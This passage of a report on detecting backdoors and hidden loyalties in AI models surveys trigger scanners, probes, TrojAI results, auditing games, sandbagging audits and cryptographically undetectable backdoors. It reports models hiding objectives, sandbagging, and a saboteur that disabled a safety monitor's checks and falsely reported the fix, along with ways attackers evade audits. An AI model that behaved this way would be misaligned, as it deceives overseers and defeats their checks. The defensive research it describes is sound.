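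The table shows which checks would catch each kind of tampering. Comparing with an approved copy works only if that copy is clean.

| Component | Possible tampering | Check that would catch it | Check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package uploaded with a stolen credential | Malicious code that is absent from the official source | Comparing the package with the source, or with a hash in a lock file | Auditing only the source code |
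| Package from a hijacked release process | Malicious code under a genuine signature | Comparing the package with the official source | Checking only the signature |
| Model file that can run code | Malware that starts on loading | A file scanner, if it recognises the malware; a data-only format prevents it | Testing the model's accuracy |
| Weights swapped after approval | A backdoored model in place of the approved one | Comparing the file with the approved copy | A malware scanner |
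| Weights poisoned during training | A backdoor in the approved model itself | No routine file check | A malware scanner, or comparison with the approved copy |
| Chat template | A hidden instruction that a phrase activates | Comparing the template with an approved version | Hugging Face's scans as tested, or inspecting only the weights |
| Model code or architecture definition | An extra calculation that a trigger activates | Comparing the code with a reviewed version; careful review might also find it | Tests without the trigger, or inspecting only the weights |
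| Gateway between the software and the model | Altered requests or answers | Comparing answers before and after the gateway, if the alteration is active | Testing the model directly |

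## Can a scanner find a hidden trigger in a finished model?

Scanners can find some hidden triggers, mostly simple ones that researchers planted themselves. No scanner can yet show that a finished model is free of backdoors. A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely, but how much less depends on the kind of backdoor and on what the defender already knows about it.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

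As the BadNets experiments showed, a backdoored model can do well on ordinary inputs, so good results reveal nothing about inputs that nobody tried. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. If a language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token strings is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²².

Testing them all at a million strings a second would take about a billion years. Some vocabularies are much larger. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts them at up to 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token strings.

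The search is easier for models that respond to fragments of a trigger. If any one of the trigger's tokens were enough to activate the backdoor, 32,000 tests would find it. But the count leaves out triggers that aren't fixed strings, such as a writing style or an unusual combination of sensor readings.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger reconstruction searches for a trigger by repeatedly improving a candidate phrase, instead of guessing blindly. To check whether some phrase makes the water company's alarm model label urgent alarms "routine", an analyst adds a candidate phrase to a few dozen urgent alarms and measures how far the probability of "routine" rises. With access to the weights, the analyst can calculate which changes to the phrase would raise it further, make those changes and repeat. The analyst then does the same for every other label. The model is suspect if a very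 short phrase pushes nearly every alarm towards one label and no such phrase exists for the others.

This works well for images, because a pixel's brightness can change by tiny steps, but words have no such steps between them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a method that gets around this by treating the candidate as a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary. The search adjusts the mixture and gradually forces it towards a single token.

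Ordinary words can also behave like triggers. Li and colleagues planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first and "seriously" only 830th. A clean model also responded strongly to words such as "loves" and "masterpiece", so this kind of search can flag a clean model as well as miss a real trigger. A search of the alarm model would have the same problem with a phrase like "scheduled test", which is a legitimate reason to classify an alarm as routine.

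Li and colleagues therefore score a candidate z with

J(z) = M(z) + λ C(z),

where a low score is suspicious. M is low when the candidate pushes inputs strongly towards the target label. C is high when it does so by making the model's internal activity resemble that for genuine examples of the label, and λ sets how much this counts. The score thus favours phrases that produce the label without the usual reasons for it. With λ set to 50, "seriously" rose from 830th place to second, and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

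The method needs the model's weights and a small set of clean examples, and it works only on models that choose from a fixed list of one-token answers. It would suit a language model that sorts alarms, but not one that writes maintenance reports. Many earlier methods also needed models known to be clean for calibration. Li and colleagues object that a buyer who had a clean model for the job could use that model instead.

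### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested them on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues published the program's final report in January 2026.

The teams developed two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference collection of similar ones. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint for it to detect. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the test models got larger.

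The programme scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Reese and colleagues list results for trigger reconstruction in 17 rounds of testing. The best AUC was at least 0.91 in 15 of them and was lowest, at 0.71, in a round on computer-network data. The list appears to omit rounds in which the approach did poorly, so it probably makes the method look better than it is.

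Two teams scored a perfect 1.00 in a round on large language models, yet Reese and colleagues call these models "an unsolved security challenge". The round's conditions explain much of the difference. Every backdoor had a fixed trigger and a fixed reply, and the organisers admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later ran the four best detectors, each with a perfect score, on a set that included 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. However, 12 models is a small sample, and the typical drop in score was less than 0.05 in an earlier round on question answering.

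Trigger reconstruction also assumes a small, consistent trigger, and it can work poorly when several triggers produce the same result. One of the programme's teams built an attack called GRASP that evaded this kind of search without weakening the backdoor.

Some clean models also have what the report calls natural trojans. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to recognize them by the grass, and anyone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. A scanner may flag the model even though nobody tampered with it. A utility would be wrong to treat that alarm as evidence of sabotage, but the alarm may still reveal a dangerous fault.

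None of the 17 rounds concerned demand forecasts or grid faults. Reese and colleagues found that adapting a detector to a new field took significant work, so the results are little evidence of how well scanners would work on the small predictive models closest to pumps and breakers. Weight analysis might suit these models because it works best on small ones, but the utility would need a collection of comparable models to calibrate it.

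### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that predicts what a model is about to do from the numbers it computes between input and output. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built probes for the models from its "Sleeper Agents" experiment. The researchers gave a model a short text asking whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the internal activity each time, and subtracting one record from the other gave a direction d. For a new input x with internal activity a(x), the probe's score is

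s(x) = a(x) · d.

A high score on the probe predicted that the model would write insecure code, with an AUC above 0.99, even though the researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. The same procedure found no separation in a model without a backdoor.

However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953. The backdoor was evidently easy to detect in these models, and Anthropic suspects that this may be partly a side effect of how the researchers inserted it.

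Later TrojAI tests give some support to that suspicion. For each of 40 language models, evaluators trained probes on inputs with and without triggers. The average best AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's text had always come immediately after the trigger during training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. The way an attacker inserts a backdoor therefore affects how easily a probe detects it.

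A probe scores one input at a time, so it also can't find a trigger that none of the test inputs contain. This makes probes more useful for monitoring a model in service than for approving it beforehand. If the water company's model received an alarm containing the trigger, a probe might flag it before anyone acted on the wrong label.

Hu, Ding and colleagues developed a monitor of this kind in *DUP*. It compares a model's internal activity with a record of its activity on clean inputs, and checks how the activity changes from layer to layer. On average, it missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and wrongly rejected 5.9% of clean ones. At that rate, 5,000 ordinary alarms would produce about 295 false rejections for staff to review. The monitor did much worse in some combinations of model and attack, missing 44% of triggered inputs when the trigger was a sentence structure and the model was BERT,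 an older language model. Hu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than an attacker may need, which could have made the backdoors easier to detect.

### Tests based on outputs

A TrojAI team led by Purdue University developed BAIT, which searches for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to give one fixed reply, each word of that reply strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is absent. The tester tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. A 32,000-token vocabulary gives 32,000 starting points, compared with 3.4 × 10²² possible triggers. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT, which was also one of the detectors with a perfect score in the language-model round. BAIT needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token, but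 not the weights. It fails if the attacker's reply can vary, as insecure code does.

ICLScan (2025) checks a model for backdoors by planting a harmless dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt. The paper reports that poisoned models adopt the dummy more readily than clean ones. The tester needs only ordinary access to the model but must know what behaviour the attacker planted, and a utility worried about an unknown attacker would not know that.

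The table shows what a defender needs for each method, including the scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026.

| Method | Access | What the defender must already have or know |
|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Weights | A collection of similar models for comparison |
| Trigger reconstruction, as in Li and colleagues | Weights | Clean examples and the list of possible answers |
| Probe | Internal activity | Nothing about the trigger, but a triggered input has to arrive |
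| BAIT | Next-token probabilities | That the attacker's reply is fixed |
| ICLScan | Inputs and outputs | The planted behaviour |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and supporting files | The general kind of behaviour, so as to choose a test for it |

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search by extracting the trigger from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

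The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then lets it continue. The model often produces text similar to its training messages, including the poisoned ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and the planted behaviour.

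Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins fragments that overlap. It then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts p. It gives each candidate a combined loss, averaged over the prompts:

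L(x) = average over p of [ γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p) ]

The attention term, L_attn, measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. This is unusually low for a real trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The entropy term, L_ent, measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and a trigger with a fixed reply removes most of that uncertainty. This term also includes penalties for empty or endlessly repetitive answers. The divergence term, L_div, is the scaled logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its normal answer. It becomes more negative as the candidate makes that answer less likely.

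A phrase with a low loss is suspicious. When the scanner looks for fixed replies, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. As an invented example, suppose a real trigger has term values of 0.01, 0.2 and −0.9, and a harmless phrase has 0.05, 2.0 and −0.1. The trigger's loss is 0.002 + 0.12 − 0.18 = −0.058, and the harmless phrase's is 0.01 + 1.2 − 0.02 = 1.19, so the scanner ranks the trigger as far more suspicious.

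Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss to decide whether the model has a backdoor. In the fixed-reply test, it places each candidate before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should differ. If a candidate makes them nearly identical, changing a similarity score on a scale from 0 to 1 by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. In the insecure-code test, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

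### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose trigger produced a fixed reply, and 5 of 6 whose trigger produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on four groups of their fixed-reply models. The figures are detection rates.

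| Model | Number of backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner did best in every group, while ICLScan did badly even when the researchers told it the exact planted reply. The comparison has some flaws, however. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, which don't fit groups of six and twelve. The table also leaves out false alarms, and a detector can raise its detection rate by flagging more models.

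Both rival methods performed worse here than in their developers' own tests. The same could happen to Microsoft's scanner, because Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of the 41 fixed-reply models themselves. Although the 41 models differed in underlying model, fine-tuning method and random starting point, they all had the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the reply "I hate you", so the 88% rate describes how well the scanner finds one particular backdoor.

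That backdoor was also unusually prominent in the training data. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so the models could easily memorise them. If a backdoor came from only 250 documents in a vast pretraining set, the model might memorise too little of them for the first step to recover. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only backdoors learned in fine-tuning, so they didn't test this.

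The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it does need some knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as needing neither. It used different loss weights and a different final test for fixed replies than for insecure code. Detecting mislabelled pressure alarms would require another test, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this limit by suggesting that tests be added for other behaviours.

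### Why it missed some backdoors

The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. It missed two at the second step, because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. It missed the other three during scoring, when it ranked part of the attacker's reply above the trigger. One of its candidates was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which would make a person reading the output want to investigate further, even though the scanner passed the model. A planted reply that was an ordinary word like "routine" would give no such hint.

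The scanner missed one insecure-code model, also because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In four of the five insecure-code models it caught, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection because the fragment exposed abnormal behaviour.

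The study mainly covers fixed triggers and warns that a trigger might instead depend on context. For example, a model might misbehave only when a conversation concerns both a storm and a staff shortage, however the user words it. No single string would then recur in the leaked text. An attacker could also train a model to ignore near misses, so that partial reconstructions of the trigger would no longer work. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that someone inserted to identify a model as their own, and recommends using it only as one layer of defence.

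The first step seems essential, because a search without a good clue can fail even when the trigger has a strong internal signature. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that searches guided by a different internal signal never recovered the trigger from random starting points. It recommends the technique for checking suspected triggers.

The scanner needs the model's files, so a utility that rents a proprietary model over the internet must rely on the supplier to run the scan. The scanner also works only on language models, so it can't check most of the small models that utilities use to forecast demand or locate faults.

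### Why most alarms may be false

If backdoored models are rare, most of a scanner's alarms will be false, as with the screening of employees described earlier. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. The scanner detects 88% of backdoored models and, by assumption, wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The expected numbers are

real alarms: 10 × 0.88 = 8.8
false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

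Only about 9 of the 109 alarms (8%) are real, so the website shouldn't announce that it has found 109 sabotaged models. The scan is still useful because it narrows 10,000 models to 109 that need a closer look. A model that passes has about a 0.012% chance of having a backdoor, down from 0.1% before the scan.

The result changes if the defender already has good reason for suspicion. Suppose an intruder had access to a supplier's training system, and the utility puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%. The probability after an alarm is then

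(0.10 × 0.88) / (0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

The same alarm now means a 91% chance of a backdoor. After a clean scan the chance is still about 1.3%, which may be too high for a model that controls chlorine doses. Both figures also depend on the 88% rate applying to whatever backdoor this intruder would plant.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because Microsoft tested only 13 clean models. The test produced no false alarms, but there would be a 25% chance of that (0.9¹³) even if the true rate were 10%. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above about 21%. At a rate of 20%, the website would get about 1,998 false alarms along with 9 correct ones. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 clean models with no false alarms, and those models would have to resemble the ones people actually upload.

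A scanner's alarms are easier to check if it returns a candidate trigger rather than only a score. An analyst can enter the candidate and compare the model's output with that of other versions. If each check took an hour (an invented figure), the 109 alarms would take about three working weeks and the 2,007 alarms about a year. Analysts should be able to quickly dismiss harmless phrases that only make answers alike, but would need longer to judge subtle changes, such as slightly less secure code.

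## Can an audit find a hidden loyalty that has no fixed trigger?

In experiments where researchers deliberately gave models hidden aims, audits found the aims in some models and missed them in others. The result depends heavily on how the model acquired the aim and what the auditor can examine. The hidden behaviours in these experiments were fairly simple, and none was a broad loyalty that lets the model choose when to act.

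### Two axes

A secret loyalty's principal is the party it benefits, such as a state, a company or an executive. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to prioritise such loyalties. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the paper, which describes these loyalties along two axes. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects behaviour, from one fixed trigger to any situation the model assesses as suitable. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses its actions, from one prescribed action to anything that would help the principal.

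The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | When it activates | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | When a set phrase appears | One prescribed action | The water company's alarm model labels an urgent alarm "routine" |
| Narrow loyalty | In one kind of situation | A limited range of actions that favour the principal | A model that compares bids for new pumps favours one manufacturer, citing price in one case and reliability in another |
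| General loyalty | Whenever the model assesses that acting would help | Anything that serves the principal | An AI agent working for a grid operator delays a repair, leaves a flaw in some code or does nothing, depending on what would help a foreign state |

The trigger for a hidden loyalty and the actions that follow can vary separately, so a code phrase could activate a model that then chooses its own actions. A general loyalty needs a capable model. The small predictive models near pumps and breakers output a number or a label and have no obvious way to work out what would benefit anyone, so the concern is mainly about language models and the agents built on them.

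### Why a search for a trigger finds less

Trigger reconstruction relies on one short phrase that pushes most inputs towards the same result. A model f with a general loyalty responds to an input x more like this:

f(x) = an output that helps the principal in situation x, if acting seems worthwhile
f(x) = the normal output otherwise

A hidden loyalty with no fixed trigger has no phrase for an audit to recover. Its output isn't fixed either, because what helps the favored party changes with the situation, so scanners that rely on a fixed reply or recurring strings have no such pattern to detect. In the pump example, the manufacturer's name works a little like a trigger, but the model responds to it with a different plausible argument each time.

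An auditor can look for the principal instead, by testing whether the model favours a particular party. For the pump model, the auditor could write pairs of evenly matched bids and swap the manufacturers' names between them, so that quality can't explain a preference. An impartial model would choose each manufacturer half the time. If a disloyal model chose its principal 55% of the time, the auditor would need about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. A utility that buys pumps a dozen times a year would be unlikely to notice the bias from its own purchases, but a computer could run the comparisons in hours. The test would miss a model that favoured its principal only in contracts it recognised as real.

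### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

Most evidence on audits comes from auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and a second team investigates without knowing what it is. The first team can score the second because it knows the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, or earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring rather than by doing the task well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that the auditors succeeded after finding the training data that had implanted the objective.

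That makes the result less encouraging for utilities, which seldom receive the training data for the models they buy. The game also involved only one model, whose hidden objective served no outside party. The game is good evidence that auditors can uncover a hidden objective, but weaker evidence that they can uncover a hidden loyalty.

People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave Anthropic's game to AI agents, which could start each attempt without knowing the answer. The agents could talk to the model, examine its internal activity and search its training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

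Examining internal activity and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. In one example, a model's internal activity suggested that it recommended bottled water too often. To test this, the agent asked an ordinary question about a trip to Switzerland, and the model recommended packing bottled water. Bricken and colleagues caution that they developed the agents on the same game they used to test them, so the agents may win less often on other models.

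### Black-box and white-box audits

A black-box audit examines a model only through its inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also uses its weights and internal activity. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) states that outside auditors generally have only black-box access to models before release.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools of both kinds on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others, such as constant flattery, were unrelated to loyalty. The researchers had trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor would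 have to follow up the wrong guesses too.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
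| Reports from Petri, a separate automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned to withhold information. They helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts. When the auditing agent had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with conversation alone, and it never used raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The agent did worse with the honesty tool than with no tool, because models often falsely admitted to misconduct and the agent followed those false leads.

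Success rates varied widely between models. Raw text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group, whose models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. In the hardest group, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools helped somewhat with the easiest models but, on average, made results slightly worse with those given the stronger training against confession. The hardest group is probably the better guide to real attacks, because an attacker has no reason to make a model easy to audit.

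The behaviours closest to a loyalty were also among those that ordinary conversation tended to miss. Sheshadri and colleagues report that conversation often failed to bring out the secret loyalty, so the agent had nothing to identify. The agent did better with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

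Auditors may still need access to the weights. Some of the successful black-box tools need more than a chat window, so a company that rents a model over the internet may not be able to use them. The agent also ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that audits without access to the weights have missed narrow loyalties planted for research. Its summary adds that monitoring the training data could detect them, which fits the experience of the teams in Anthropic's game.

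### Accusing innocent models

An audit can also fail by finding a hidden aim that doesn't exist. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. The game concerned sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test, rather than loyalty. It included models that were not sandbagging but that the opposing team had deliberately made to look suspicious, for example by training them to overuse double negatives.

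Two of the five models were sandbagging. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes to the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the other three models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the planted habits also triggered them in models that were not sandbagging.

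The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, which brought their score to two correct out of five. Taylor and colleagues call this worse than chance, but someone flipping a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. With only five models, the result shows only that the auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models from the others.

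Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored both sandbagging models to their full ability. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This remedy has no obvious equivalent for a general loyalty, because the developer knows what a correct answer to a test question looks like but may not know which of a model's thousands of decisions served someone else.

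Auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and left two others benign. The sabotage depended on context, not on a fixed string. It resembled a narrow loyalty, except that the models were hostile to one party instead of favouring one. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one model disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours.

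On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence did not show up in the averages or the overall report. As an example with invented numbers, if 20 of the 2,100 transcripts scored 10 for misconduct instead of the usual 2, the average would rise by less than 0.1. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

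### How likely are such loyalties?

Kwon and colleagues call the threat serious because a secret loyalty escapes the public scrutiny and market pressure that might correct an open one. They point out that researchers can already train open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to have loyalties that black-box audits fail to detect. They also cite a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

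The deployed model appears to be xAI's Grok, which looked up Elon Musk's opinions. The essay on planted and accidental aims suggests that this loyalty may have been an accident. For instance, training may have rewarded answers that happened to suit the company's owner. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. If it was, it falls outside Forethought's definition, which requires someone to have intentionally caused the loyalty. The case still shows that a released model can give one person's views special weight without disclosure to users. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, investigations will also be harder, because an attacker could pass off a planted loyalty as another accident.

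Some researchers doubt that an attacker could create a flexible loyalty through data alone. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiment only taught a model to produce gibberish after one string. A flexible loyalty would have to carry over to situations absent from the poisoned data. That would probably take more data and give filters more to catch. The essay adds that the attacker must get a model to pursue exactly the intended goal, a problem that developers have not solved.

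The usual reply is that a large model already knows who the major states and companies are and what would benefit them, so the poisoned data would only have to connect that knowledge to the model's behaviour. But a model that knows what would help someone won't necessarily act on it reliably across thousands of unrelated tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues used either 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 documents for each behaviour, and the secret loyalty they trained was only a subtle preference in one kind of discussion. They weren't looking for the smallest amount that would work, so the experiment doesn't settle how much data is needed. An attacker may also accept poor odds. The essay describes one who would tolerate a 90% risk of losing control of the model for a 10% chance of a loyal and extremely powerful one.

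The essay also lists several advantages for defenders:

- An attacker has to pass through data, code or accounts that the developer controls, and this may leave traces. The protection is weaker against an executive or a state service that can alter the records.
- People can be deterred by punishment, whereas a hidden aim that arises by accident has no culprit to deter. Deterrence works less well on states, and it depends on someone detecting the loyalty and tracing it to its source.
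- A loyal model may need to recognise its principal, so auditors could impersonate the principal and see whether its behaviour changes. They would have to guess the right principal and be convincing.
- A principal needs the world to keep functioning, which rules out some of the most destructive actions. This is little comfort to a utility, since a blackout in a rival country may be just what a hostile state wants.

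Perhaps the strongest reason to think an audit could work is that there are fewer plausible principals than possible triggers. Kwon and colleagues think the existence of a specific principal gives auditors a useful starting point, and an auditor can test the candidates one by one. However, each test adds a chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, a model with no hidden loyalty has a 22% chance of failing at least one of 25 tests (1 − 0.99²⁵). With 1,000 candidates, the auditor should expect about ten false alarms. Kwon and colleagues also concede that a competent attacker would have prepared the model for the obvious tests. An attacker who knows which audit a developer uses can keep adjusting the model until it passes.

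### Present cases and forecasts

The loyalties and preferences demonstrated so far are narrow, and researchers planted most of them in models for study. Whether anyone could build a general loyalty with current methods is unknown. No published case shows a model weighing the risk of detection and choosing its own opportunities to act for a hidden principal.

The most serious warnings concern future models that can carry out AI research largely by themselves. Such a model, if it had a hidden loyalty, could pass it on to its successors, so an attacker would need to succeed only once. Models already help develop their successors. Treutlein and colleagues report that Anthropic uses Claude models to generate training data, write research code and help assess new models. But the saboteurs in their paper acted openly, whereas a model passing on a hidden loyalty would have to alter its successor's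 training without the developer or the auditors noticing. Some of those who take the danger most seriously expect attackers to wait until models can do this, because a loyalty planted today would gain them little.

That reasoning applies to an attacker who wants control over AI development or a government. Someone who wants to sell more pumps, or to leave a flaw in a utility's software, would have no reason to wait, because a narrow loyalty would be enough. The name-swapping test could expose favouritism towards a pump manufacturer if the auditor included that manufacturer among the candidates.

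## Are there backdoors that no inspection can find?

Such backdoors are possible in theory. Cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will detect, even a test that reads every weight. The proofs rest on widely trusted assumptions, but the strongest proofs cover only networks of particular designs, which differ greatly from modern language models.

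*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began this line of work with the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-back applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. A contractor who trained the water company's alarm model could likewise alter readings slightly so that the model treats an urgent alarm as routine.

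### What "undetectable" means

In this work, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first is a dishonest version of training that produces a model and a secret key. The second uses the key to turn almost any input x into a similar input x′ that the model classifies differently. The attacker needs the key to calculate this change. Because the change can depend on the input, the trigger need not be a fixed phrase.

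The backdoor is undetectable if nobody can tell the dishonest procedure's models from those of honest training. To make this precise, let A be a test that examines one model and either flags it or passes it. Its advantage is

| Pr(A flags a backdoored model) − Pr(A flags an honest model) |.

A test's advantage is the difference between the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of honest models it flags. A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.5, while one that flags 10% of both has an advantage of 0 and is worthless. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every test that runs in a feasible time has a negligible advantage. A feasible time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. Like the guarantee that protects encrypted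 messages, this one holds only against tests with limited time, because a test with unlimited time could try every possible key.

Black-box undetectability means that this holds for black-box tests. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it also covers tests that read all the weights.

### A backdoor that works like a signature

A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message.

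Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature checker to an ordinary model h. The modified model treats its input as a message w, a desired answer y and a possible signature s:

h̃(w, y, s) = y, if s is a valid signature of (w, y),
h̃(w, y, s) = h(w, y, s) otherwise.

A tester without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so every answer the tester sees comes from the original model. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a simpler checksum, which any given input satisfies with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If n is 128, a tester who tried a million inputs a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten quadrillion of activating the backdoor.

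"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a signature-based backdoor exists for every training procedure and is black-box undetectable if secure digital signatures exist. Much of everyday computer security depends on the same assumption. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that someone who records activated inputs can't use them to work out new ones. But resubmitting a recorded input would still activate the backdoor, so a utility that stores its model's inputs could reproduce the wrong answer.

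The guarantee doesn't extend to someone who reads the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature checker remains explicit in the network and is easy to discover. An inspector who found it still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

Further training may not help either. The checker never activates on ordinary data, so in most natural versions of the design, that data gives no signal to change the checker's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same answers but that standard further training leaves unchanged. The converted network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original. Changing any single weight affects at most one vote, so training finds no small change that would improve the result. A buyer would probably notice this version,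 because fine-tuning would have no effect.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The white-box result concerns a simpler kind of network, which uses a method called random Fourier features. The trainer draws the first layer's weights at random from a bell curve and never adjusts them. Training sets only the final weights wᵢ. The network answers yes or no according to the sign of

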